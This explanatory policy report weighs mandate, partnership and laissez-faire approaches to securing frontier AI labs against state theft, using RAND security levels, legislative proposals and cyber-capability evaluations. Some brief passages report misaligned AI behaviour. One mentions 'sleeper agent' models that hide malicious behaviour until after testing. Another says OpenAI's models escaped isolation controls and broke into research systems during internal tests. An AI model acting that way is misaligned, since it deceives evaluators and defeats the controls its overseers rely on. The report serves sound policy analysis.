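# The disagreements behind mandate, partnership and laissez-faire positions on AI lab security

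## The three positions and the five questions that divide them

AI lab security means protecting the companies that train advanced AI models from theft, spying and sabotage. A frontier lab is a company whose models are at or near the highest level of capability at the time; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known American examples. Since about 2023, officials, researchers and the labs have argued over who should decide how well a frontier lab defends itself. Some want the US government to set rules and enforce them, some want it to offer help that labs may refuse, and some want the labs to decide. The argument is mainly about state attackers, meaning foreign intelligence or military services and groups working for them.

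### What a state would want from a lab

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, have drawn more attention than any other asset. Whoever holds a copy can run and modify the model. The American nonprofit research organization RAND (2024) focused its study *Securing AI Model Weights* on them for two reasons. First, weights are the product of every expensive input to training, including computing power, data and years of research. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs the model's basic design, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Second, a lab can guard weights more easily than ideas, because weights fill terabytes of storage and few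 employees need to copy them.

Ideas are valuable too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, examines the techniques and know-how that improve models or make them cheaper to train. It reports that from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief can run a model as soon as he has its weights, whereas he needs chips, data and engineers to apply a stolen training method, but he can then use it in every model he trains afterward. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings to make a model more useful. A state that had obtained it before publication could have improved each generation of its own models. Methods are also hard to protect because they are spread across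 code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some can be explained in a short conversation.

Labs also hold internal models, which they are still testing or keep for their own research. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article published in The Cipher Brief in the first half of 2025, treats these as the main target, since they can be more capable than any model on sale and some of them speed up AI research. Its author worries that Chinese hackers could come to know more about them than American security officials do. The article also raises the risk of sabotage. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that behave well in tests and maliciously later, and an intruder might plant such behavior in a model meant for the military. Research plans are a lesser target. A rival cannot run them but could learn from them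 which approaches the lab has abandoned and where it is putting its money.

Stealing a model's weights differs from misusing a public product. A state can open a chatbot account and ask for help with hacking, but the lab still runs the model, so it can refuse the request, keep a record and close the account. Someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines, train away the refusals and use it without the lab seeing. RAND therefore treated misuse of a legitimate product as a separate problem.

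Distillation falls between the two. It means training one model on another's outputs, which copies some of the capability without taking the weights. An article in Just Security acknowledges that the technique is common and often legitimate, but describes the distillation campaigns disclosed in February 2026 as part of an industrial-scale theft of American capabilities by Chinese labs. RAND also lists distillation among the ways to steal a model. Guarding a data center does little against distillers, however, because they can get access as customers. The lab has to monitor accounts and limit queries instead.

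### RAND's five security levels

People on all sides of the debate describe a lab's defenses with a scale from RAND's 2024 study. Each security level (SL) is defined by the most capable attacker a lab could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the level should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists: skilled individuals, and capable groups making a moderate or untargeted effort |
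| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, including industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in most of their standard operations, which the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations, of which there are only a handful |

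The levels are cumulative. RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL3 includes the security standard that the Pentagon applies to contractors with sensitive defense information, and SL5 calls for protection equal to that of Top Secret intelligence. RAND is also more cautious about SL5, writing that a lab at SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while a lab at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 it judged that no lab could yet reach SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes that level as a combination of cyber, physical, insider and supply chain security, so better software alone would not be enough to reach it.

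Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later developed a parallel scale for training methods. A lab could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if it thought spies were more likely to target the weights. Neither study prescribes a level for any particular lab. This leaves open who should choose the level and who should check that the lab has reached it, which the three positions disagree about.

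### One lab, three answers

A hypothetical lab is training a model more capable than any on the market. Its security team thinks the lab is at SL3, meaning it could stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee, but probably not a serious attempt by a foreign intelligence service. Moving to SL4 would be expensive and would slow the researchers down.

Supporters of a mandate think government should set and enforce binding security requirements for frontier labs. Our imaginary lab would receive a required level and a deadline. Inspectors would visit, government hackers might test the defenses, and a lab that kept failing would face fines or an order to suspend work. Its executives could dispute the details, but they could not decide that SL3 was good enough. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) states the premise behind this view, that lab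 security is a national security responsibility and not a private business decision. That premise alone does not justify a mandate, since a government can also meet a responsibility by helping.

Under the partnership position, the government offers labs intelligence, testing, vetting and standards, which they may accept or decline. Intelligence agencies would tell a lab which foreign groups were probing its network. A government red team, meaning hackers who imitate a real attacker, would offer to break in and report what it found. The lab could take the briefings, turn down the red team and stay at SL3. The program in The Cipher Brief mostly fits this position, with threat briefings, voluntary guidelines and a lead agency for the sector, but its author also suggests that the administration consider security requirements for models that companies store or train abroad.

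Under the laissez-faire position, labs choose their own security in response to market incentives and existing law. The imaginary lab would weigh the cost of SL4 against the risk of losing its most valuable property, and if it misjudged, its investors and customers would suffer first. The government would still prosecute a thief under trade secret and computer crime laws, as it would for any other company. Support for this view can be conditional. Lawfare, writing about AI policy in general, described a camp that included the Trump administration and favored limited intervention until evidence showed that existing law had failed. By the spring of 2026, Lawfare thought the era of limited intervention was ending.

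The three positions are points on a spectrum. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sets out four options that run from government-enforced standards to self-regulation, the last of which combines self-regulation with voluntary government help. This report separates those two because some people object to government help on the grounds that it costs public money and lets agencies see inside a company. Partnership can also be hard to distinguish from a mandate, since a lab that depends on official goodwill may find it hard to decline an offer. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) applies the word "licensing" to a framework that the administration had not published.

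A person can hold different positions on different security measures. In penetration testing, for example, friendly hackers look for a way into a network. Someone might want government tests to be compulsory, on the grounds that government teams can draw on classified knowledge of how Chinese and Russian intelligence services work and that a lab has reasons to avoid an embarrassing result. The same person might want staff vetting to stay voluntary, because full security clearances require US citizenship, as Mitch and colleagues point out, and AI research relies heavily on people born abroad. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that vetting based on individual risk would let labs keep recruiting the best researchers from other countries. A reader who accepts their argument might move toward the mandate position on vetting without changing position on anything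 else.

### Cruxes and talking points

People defend their positions with many reasons, most of which could be refuted without changing the position. A crux is a question whose answer would change it. Sabien observes in *Double Crux*, an essay on how to disagree productively, that people who argue to win have a motive to hide their cruxes. They may mix the real one in with many supporting points and let the other side waste its time on the rest.

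An argument is a crux for someone if they would change position on learning it was wrong. Otherwise it is a talking point. Suppose a critic of mandates says that security rules would crush small AI companies. If he would support a rule that exempted those companies, the burden on them is a crux for him. If he would still object because he does not trust the agency that would write the rule, trust in government is closer to the crux. The same test applies to a supporter of mandates who cites Chinese espionage. It is a crux for her if she would drop the demand after a credible review found that labs could already keep Chinese intelligence services out.

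Many real positions rest on several cruxes, and a new answer to one may only make a person less confident. Two opponents may also have different cruxes. If one person wants a mandate because she expects decisive AI within two years, and another opposes it because he distrusts the government, a better forecast could change her mind without changing his.

### The five questions

Five questions seem to account for most of the disagreement. One is how soon models will become strategically decisive, meaning capable enough that possessing one would shift the balance of power between states. This could happen next year, in several decades or never. The timing determines whether a theft would hurt the country or mainly the company, and how much time there is to prepare. Mitch and colleagues treat perceived risk as one of the main guides to policy. In their view, strict government rules may be warranted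 if AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter arrangements may be enough if the danger is moderate.

Another question is how well private firms can resist state attackers. That depends on both ability and will. The leading labs have money, skilled engineers and a strong interest in keeping what they have built. But they are also racing each other, and a lab that slows down to secure itself may fall behind. According to IAPS's *After Mythos*, a 2026 think-tank paper named for an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, current security at most frontier companies is too weak for the national security risks involved.

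People also disagree about whether government can be trusted to act competently and with restraint. Competence includes hiring people who understand the technology, updating rules as attacks change and protecting what inspectors learn. Restraint means using power over labs only for security. An agency could do well on one and badly on the other.

Another question is how much openness is worth. Openness here covers open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download), published research and the free movement of staff and ideas between organizations. According to SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side*, an industry letter of 2026 argued that open weights keep competition alive and let hospitals, farms and small businesses run capable AI on their own machines. Secrecy gives up some of these benefits. For any one model, a lab has to choose between openness and secrecy, because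 guarding the weights is pointless once anyone can download them. For training methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the choice between sharing and control "highly contested" and take no side.

The last question is whether security costs fall evenly on competitors, because uneven costs can change who wins. A fixed cost weighs more on a small firm than on a large one, only firms that volunteer pay for voluntary measures, and an American rule does not bind a lab in China. Mitch and colleagues see arguments for and against a common rule. Labs may underinvest in security if they believe their peers are doing so, but a strict common rule may favor rich companies and foreign ones.

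The table gives the answer that each position usually assumes.

| Question | Mandate | Partnership | Laissez-faire |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon will models be strategically decisive? | Within a few years, too soon to wait for voluntary improvement | Perhaps soon, so preparation should start now | Later or gradually, with time to react |
| How well can private firms resist state attackers? | Badly, and competition weakens their will to try | Badly alone, better with government intelligence and testing | Well enough, because they have the most to lose |
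| Can government act competently and with restraint? | Enough to write and enforce rules | Enough to help, less surely enough to command | Rarely; rules would lag behind attacks or serve other ends |
| What is openness worth? | Less than secrecy, at the frontier | A good deal, so labs should choose what to protect | A great deal, for both competition and research |
| Do security costs fall evenly? | Only if a rule binds every lab | No, so government should carry part of them | No, and a rule would make it worse for small and American firms |

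This is a simplification, and not everyone fits it. Someone who expects decisive AI very soon may oppose a mandate because she fears what a government would do with control over such AI. Someone who expects it in fifteen years may want a mandate today, because some SL5 measures take years to build.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Public statements record what people want and the reasons they give, though those reasons may be talking points. Forecasts and capability tests address timing. Security assessments address whether labs could withstand attacks, and they rely on expert judgment; RAND interviewed about 30 specialists for its 2024 study. Incident reports describe real thefts, but only those that were noticed and disclosed, and many of RAND's national security interviewees said that most of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Case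 studies of nuclear plants or chemical facilities show how mandates work in industries where the danger is familiar. The government's observed conduct toward AI companies is the most direct evidence on trust, but it covers only a few years. Measurements of how people use open models, and how far those models trail closed ones, help estimate the value of openness. Company policies show what labs have promised to work on, which may differ from what they do. Even a perfect forecast and a complete record of past thefts would not show whether an agency could keep a lab's secrets or what a security rule would cost a small competitor.

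## What companies, officials and analysts have asked for, and the reasons they give

People who publish demands about AI lab security usually give a reason, and the reason usually depends on some claim about the world. That claim is a crux if the case for the demand fails without it. By this test, several of the calls for binding AI rules in 2026 depended very little on the threat of foreign spying.

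### The case for binding rules

The best-known early argument for much stricter security at AI labs came from *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He thought it plausible that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher. Such systems would then speed up their own improvement, he argued, and the resulting AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Labs had roughly the security of an ordinary startup, in his view. He wanted isolated data centers, offices built to the standard for classified work and intensive vetting of staff, and he thought labs could not manage this without the government.

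His argument depends on timing. He worried most about the training methods that labs would work out over the next year or two, so a lab that waited to tighten security would already have lost them. If decisive AI were twenty years away, most of those methods would be obsolete before they mattered to the balance of power. Labs would still have reason to protect their trade secrets, but not to treat the problem as an emergency.

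A few months earlier, *AI Action Plan* (2024), which the State Department commissioned from the consultancy Gladstone AI, had put more weight on the labs' willingness to act. It said that executives and staff had publicly acknowledged the dangers, but that competition kept pushing labs to invest in capabilities at the expense of safety and security. This argument for rules can hold even if advanced AI is expected to be many years away, but it would fail if labs could agree on a common standard and keep to it on their own.

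Feldman and colleagues addressed their eight measures of November 2026 to the president. Their premise is that the country would bear most of the loss from a theft, so the lab's commercial judgment is a poor guide to how much protection it needs. Dagher (2026), one of the three, had described a related problem two months earlier. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* reported that American firms build training data and sell it to Chinese labs, which use it in their models. The firms sell willingly and profit, but the sales may harm the country. Dagher argued that officials could stop them under existing law. Neither article would give the government much reason to step in if the loss fell mainly on the company.

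*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy document, goes furthest toward a full mandate. Federal agencies and national laboratories would publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the leading labs, with full access to facilities and models. Among other things, they would check that the safeguards protect each model from theft. The document compares the examiners to Defense Contract Management Agency staff, who work inside weapons plants and watch production.

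The comparison leaves out a difference in bargaining power. The Pentagon can inspect a weapons plant because it is buying the weapons and the contract gives it that right. A frontier lab sells mostly to businesses and the public, so the examiners would need a new law to authorize inspections. Nuclear plants, which the document also cites, are a closer match because their operators need a federal license no matter who buys the electricity.

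The document's case does not depend on espionage. It opens by objecting that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous, and most of the hazards it describes, such as biological weapons and loss of control, would remain if no foreign intelligence service ever stole a model. The case depends more on examiners being competent, since those who could not understand what they were looking at would add little safety. The document answers this doubt mainly by citing difficult things the government has done before. It does more to address the worry that examiners would overreach, by limiting them to national security and keeping them out of content moderation and business decisions.

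The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, supports a similar design for different reasons. In its August framework, ARI (2026) proposed binding federal standards and government examiners, with accredited private verifiers added only once there was a robust market that could resist capture by the companies. In September, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders for mandatory standards, arguing that technology companies cannot set their own safety rules. They cited AI systems that had escaped oversight, products that had endangered users and whistleblower accounts. The coalition would change its view only if companies became trustworthy, so proof that Chinese intelligence could not get into any American lab would barely weaken its case.

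### Reviewing models and securing labs

Much of the legislation of 2026 concerned what models can do rather than the risk of their theft. The American AI Security Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, is an example despite its title. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) full access to powerful models before release. The agency would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The result would not depend on how well the lab protects the model's weights.

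The bill is based on the premise that companies will not reliably share dangerous models unless the law compels them to. Gottheimer had made the same point in June, when the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which ML Strategies summarizes as a voluntary framework that authorizes no mandatory licensing. In the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he called the order a step in the right direction but said that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth".

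The same congressman had asked for something milder on the security of labs themselves. Gottheimer's Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would direct the NSA to write a security playbook, according to the release *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025). SC Media reported that the playbook would cover theft of weights, insider threats and cyberespionage, and that the NSA would have to work closely with the major developers. The bill places the obligation on the agency, so Gottheimer has sponsored guidance for lab security but compulsion for model review. These positions are consistent if he thinks labs want to protect their weights but may not want officials to see their test results. They would be less consistent if he came to think that labs were also neglecting to guard against theft.

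The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan House draft, would require large developers to follow their own security commitments but leave them considerable freedom over what to commit to. According to the *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from Rep. Trahan's office, they would have to publish and follow a risk framework that covers the cybersecurity of model weights. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, would write voluntary security standards. Cybersecurity Dive reports that developers would also have to retain a licensed private auditor, and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would examine the security of weights.

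| Proposal | What labs would have to do | How it treats theft from labs |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, 2025 | Nothing; the NSA writes guidance | Main subject |
| Great American AI Act draft, 2026 | Publish and follow a risk framework, hire an auditor | One topic in the framework |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Test models, report on them, run a security program | A separate set of duties |
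| American AI Security Act, September 2026 | Give the NSA access to models before release | Outside the review |
| Unsigned framework, 2026 | Meet the safeguards for each hazard level, admit examiners | One of the things examiners check |

### Help without compulsion

Supporters of partnership tend to assume that labs want better security but lack the means. In a 2024 Hoover Institution paper, Philip Zelikow, the historian who directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission, and his co-authors proposed a "historic public-private partnership" in the form of a bargain. The government would help companies get the chips, electric power, land permits, workers and data they need. The other side of the bargain is company duties, standards for security and safety, and the defense of data centers and networks. A company that could get its power plants and permits without the government's help would have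 little reason to accept the duties, and the government would then have to either give up or compel it.

Some partnership proposals would remove only one obstacle to cooperation, antitrust law. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks want to let labs share information about distillation and other threats, with safeguards against anticompetitive behavior. Rep. Whitesides's office describes a bill under which the attorney general could seek an injunction against organizations that abuse the exemption. The premise is that labs would warn each other more often if they did not fear antitrust law. The exemption will change little if labs keep quiet because an attack is embarrassing or a warning would help a rival.

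The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, also says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements. It offers labs its expertise and hopes the resulting practices could later inform formal technical standards. Partnership may therefore be a step towards a mandate, particularly while nobody is sure what a good rule would contain.

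*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written by Nevo and published by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), challenges the assumption that labs will willingly secure their systems. Nevo acknowledges that labs have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, but argues that they bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises a system. He gives the example of a foreign adversary that plants a backdoor to use in wartime.

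Suppose, using invented figures, that a theft would cost a lab $1 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and that a $300 million measure would lower the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The lab's expected saving is only $100 million, so it turns the measure down. The expected saving for everyone, including the lab, is $2.1 billion, seven times the cost. Free advice would not change the lab's decision, but a subsidy of more than $200 million or a rule with a large enough fine would. The externality that IFP describes is thus a reason for government to act, through either a funded partnership or a mandate. The choice between them depends on who should pay and on whether officials could tell if the money had improved security.

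Few participants say in advance what would make them ask for more. IAPS comes close by proposing that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence keep a list of measurable signs that AI capabilities are nearing a dangerous threshold, and tie them to planned responses such as stronger export controls. A government that adopted this proposal would have to write down in advance some of the evidence that would determine when it acts.

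### Anthropic's move toward a mandate

Anthropic changed its public position within about fifteen months. In March 2025, in its recommendations for the White House's AI Action Plan, the company asked for two partnership measures, channels for labs and intelligence agencies to share threat information and faster security clearances. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which would make security a legal duty for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

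Anthropic based its demand on the growth of AI capabilities. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company says that AI models could barely write code a few years earlier, and that in 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of severe software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. Anthropic argued that publishing safety practices, which state laws already required, was no longer enough. It also named well-resourced state actors among the attackers who would want model weights. This argument depends on how fast capabilities grow, so a long plateau would weaken it.

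The security clauses are specific about activities. A covered company would have to

- run a security program for its weights, training systems and internal development, able to withstand outsiders and insiders and "scaled to the consequences of compromise";
- describe the program publicly in general terms and give the responsible agency detailed documents on request;
- test its own defenses regularly, including the protection of its training secrets, and tell the agency what categories of problem it found and whether it has fixed them;
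- report any theft of model weights within 15 days of discovering it.

Outside evaluators with privileged access to a model would have to protect it too. Labs would get channels to report distillation attacks to the agency and to each other.

The framework is less specific about how good the defenses must be, and it names no security level. The hypothetical lab at SL3 that did not want to pay for SL4 could argue that SL3 was already in proportion to the consequences, and the agency would have no required level to cite in response. The agency could seek fines if a lab failed to run required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents such as a theft, or if it lied about its compliance. Weak security by itself is not listed as grounds for fines or for blocking new models, even if it made a theft easy.

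Anthropic's proposal is therefore a mandate for companies to have a security program, test it and be honest about it, but it leaves them much of the choice about how strong the program is. Government hackers would be involved only later, in trials that the framework recommends "as the field matures". This may reflect caution, since the framework expresses more confidence in some parts than others and raises concerns about giving officials too much discretion. Self-interest could also explain it, since a company that expected to be bound by the rule would have reason to draft it this way.

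### Reasons for leaving the choice to labs

Opponents of security mandates rarely say that theft is harmless. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and also promised to protect American AI from theft. These positions are compatible if the government acts against thieves without regulating the labs they steal from. The free-market American Enterprise Institute takes the same approach in the title of *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026). The unstated premise is that pressure from Washington can change what Chinese labs do. If it cannot, American labs must rely mostly on their own defenses, which again raises the question of who decides how strong those defenses should be.

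Another argument concerns the cost of rules in general. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) accepts that a federal AI framework could help consumers and industry, provided it replaces state laws, because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing. New evidence about spies would not affect that argument. A single nationwide security rule might even be compatible with it, if the rule were cheap enough to follow.

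The Trump administration's reasons had more to do with timing. In August 2025 David Sacks, a venture investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that forecasts of a rapid takeoff had been wrong and that the leading models were clustering at similar levels of performance. Someone who believes this has little reason to treat any one lab's weights as a vital national asset. Then Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and mainly trying to override state safety laws. They changed course when the evidence on capabilities changed, which suggests that for at least some of them, the position depended on how fast they expected AI to advance. But they moved only as far as a voluntary framework, so the new evidence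 was apparently not enough to persuade them that labs needed to be compelled.

### One premise and two conclusions

In the summer of 2024 Aschenbrenner and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, both argued that AI labs were easy to steal from. Aschenbrenner concluded that the country had to lock them down, while Zuckerberg thought secrecy was futile. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter he published that July with Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive and that most technology companies are far from being able to stop a theft. He argued that if models were closed, a few large companies and the country's rivals would still have them, but startups and universities would not. The venture investor Marc Andreessen went further in posts that year, saying he assumed that China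 had already penetrated every leading American lab and was downloading its research nightly.

Aschenbrenner and Zuckerberg both held that lab security is weak, but they reached different conclusions because they disagreed about other premises. Aschenbrenner treated the weakness as a choice that money and government help could reverse in time, while Zuckerberg treated it as a fixed condition. They also disagreed about what a thief would gain. Aschenbrenner thought a few secrets might decide which country led the world. Zuckerberg expected competition to stay so close that publishing any one model would not give away a massive advantage over the next best, and he thought a country gained more from the many people who build on its models.

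A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these premises matter. Suppose a rival getting the weights harms the country by either 100 units or 20, depending on the stakes. Releasing the weights openly brings a benefit of 20, but the rival is certain to get them. Locking a lab down subtracts 30. Both men accept that a lightly guarded lab is easy to rob, so it has a 90% chance of losing the weights in every case. The table shows the net result for the country.

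| Assumptions | Lightly guarded | Locked down | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, and lockdown cuts the chance of theft to 30% | −90 | **−60** | −80 |
| Low stakes, and lockdown cuts it to 30% | −18 | −36 | **0** |
| High stakes, and lockdown cuts it only to 80% | −90 | −110 | **−80** |

Aschenbrenner's beliefs correspond to the first row, where lockdown is best. If the stakes are lower or the lockdown is weaker, open weights are the best of the three. The 90% that both men accept doesn't affect the comparison between lockdown and open weights. It only determines how bad it is to stay closed and do little, the one policy neither of them defended.

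The table also shows that Zuckerberg would be harder to persuade than Aschenbrenner. Zuckerberg doubted both that lockdown could work and that a single model was worth so much. Refuting only one of those doubts would move him to the second or third row, where openness is still the better choice. Aschenbrenner's argument fails if either of his premises is wrong. Even so, he probably would not switch to open weights if lockdown proved hopeless, because he would have options that the table omits, such as slowing research until defenses improved.

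The table also treats a stolen model and a published one as equally harmful, which favors the case for openness. A thief may get one model late and keep it to himself, while publication also gives it to criminals and terrorists on the first day. Zuckerberg answered that wide access would let large, well-equipped institutions hold smaller bad actors in check. That adds a premise about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and his conclusion depends on it once models become useful to criminals and terrorists.

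### Reasons and interests

A person can give a sound argument for a position they hold for another reason. This is a particular problem with companies, because a security rule would help some and hurt others. Large firms, for instance, might welcome the barriers to small firms that RAND warns about.

Meta's strategy in 2024 was to release its model weights openly, so a rule requiring frontier labs to keep their weights secret would have ended it. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in his letter defending open release that selling access to models was not Meta's business. His argument matched Meta's commercial interest, so the letter cannot show which came first. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. This could reflect a sincere view of the stakes that changed as the models improved. It could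 also reflect that Meta had begun to spend far more on its models and wanted to keep them to itself.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a duty to guard weights would burden it less than a company that publishes them. It already promises some protection in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and a law would require competitors to do the same. But several clauses in Anthropic's proposal are hard to explain as self-interest. The size thresholds exempt the small firms that a large company might want to burden, and fines would rise with global revenue. Compliance would give no immunity from lawsuits, and states would keep their powers unless Congress passed something at least as strong. A company that only wanted a shield from regulation would have asked for immunity and for limits on state powers. The weak enforcement of the security program is easier to explain as self-interest.

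OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* builds on arrangements the company had already joined, such as voluntary testing by CAISI. It would make pre-release evaluations compulsory, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted in its markup of the text that the evaluator could not block a model, and that a company could release it if the evaluator missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. The institute also questioned the plan to create a private industry of assessors from nothing. It thought government assessors could be faster and more independent, since there are roughly five frontier labs to cover.

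By the autumn OpenAI was asking for more. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, businesses that deploy AI and even users to secure the systems they control. The reason it gives is that, during internal tests, OpenAI's own models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the research systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This reason is more credible because a company does not gain by reminding legislators of such an event. OpenAI may still benefit from the proposed requirement, which would spread the duty over the whole industry, including the services that host its open-weight competitors.

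Statements made against a company's interest are the most informative, along with changes of position that follow new evidence when the speaker's interests have stayed the same. By that standard, the shift inside the administration after Mythos is better evidence about timing than Zuckerberg's letter is about openness. Anthropic's change is less informative than the administration's but more so than the letter, because its models and its business were growing at the same time.

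## How soon AI models could become strategically decisive: forecasts and capability tests

The officials who changed course after Mythos were reacting to a model that could break into computers. Such a model is dangerous, but people who call AI "decisive" usually mean more than that, and they often conflate three claims. The weakest is that a criminal or terrorist could do serious harm with a model. A stronger claim is that a model lets a state spy, fight or grow its economy in ways its rivals can't match. The strongest is that this lead becomes permanent, because the leading country keeps widening it.

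Each claim can be true even if the stronger ones are false. A model might help thousands of petty criminals while adding little to what the NSA can already do. A country might gain a real advantage and lose it eight months later, when a rival's next model catches up. A model is strategically decisive if it gives its owner a large advantage, even a temporary one.

### Which claim each position needs

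The case for requiring labs to keep out criminals, roughly SL3, depends only on the claim that AI models are dangerous. The case for requiring them to withstand foreign intelligence services, at SL4 or SL5, depends mostly on the claim that models could give a country a strategic edge. If they couldn't, the main victim of a foreign theft would be the lab, which already has a reason to protect itself. Partnership requires less certainty about that edge, because threat briefings and test break-ins waste little money if it never comes.

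The most drastic proposals nearly depend on the assumption that a lead in AI would be permanent. Aschenbrenner's isolated data centers and intensive vetting would slow American research, and that slowdown is easier to justify if one theft could settle which country stays ahead. Supporters of laissez-faire can accept that some people would use models dangerously and rely on criminal law to deal with them. But to oppose rules meant to protect labs from state attackers, they have to doubt that the models give a strategic edge, doubt that rules would help, or believe that labs will defend themselves well enough without them.

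The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* accuses Anthropic of merging two claims, that advanced AI needs strong safety governance and that American labs should keep a decisive advantage over China. The article warns that Beijing will then see American safety measures as a way to shut China out, and that both governments will pull their labs closer. If so, talk of a permanent lead may give China more reason to steal from American labs.

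### What Mythos can do to a network

AISI ran the first independent tests of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Some were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

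A real intrusion requires many such steps in a row, so AISI also built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on industrial systems, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

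These networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the model started inside them and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore would not say whether Mythos Preview could defeat a well-defended target. The tests establish the claim about danger fairly well, since many real organizations have weak defenses. They are weaker evidence of an edge over a rival state, which has professionals watching its most important networks.

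The pace of improvement is easier to establish than the current level. AISI estimates the length of task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI, reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Results from METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general.

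AISI could not tell whether the two models had started a faster trend, partly because its test had too few hard tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It did so even though AISI limited how much text each model could process per task, a restriction that makes the results understate what the models can do.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a flaw in software from turning a known flaw into a working attack, two skills that press coverage tends to merge. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure the second skill. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues,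 2026) describes the model's ability in that second skill as a step change and gives it as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded among 21 notable organizations in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so some of the increase may come from more searching rather than a better model. In curl, a code library already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

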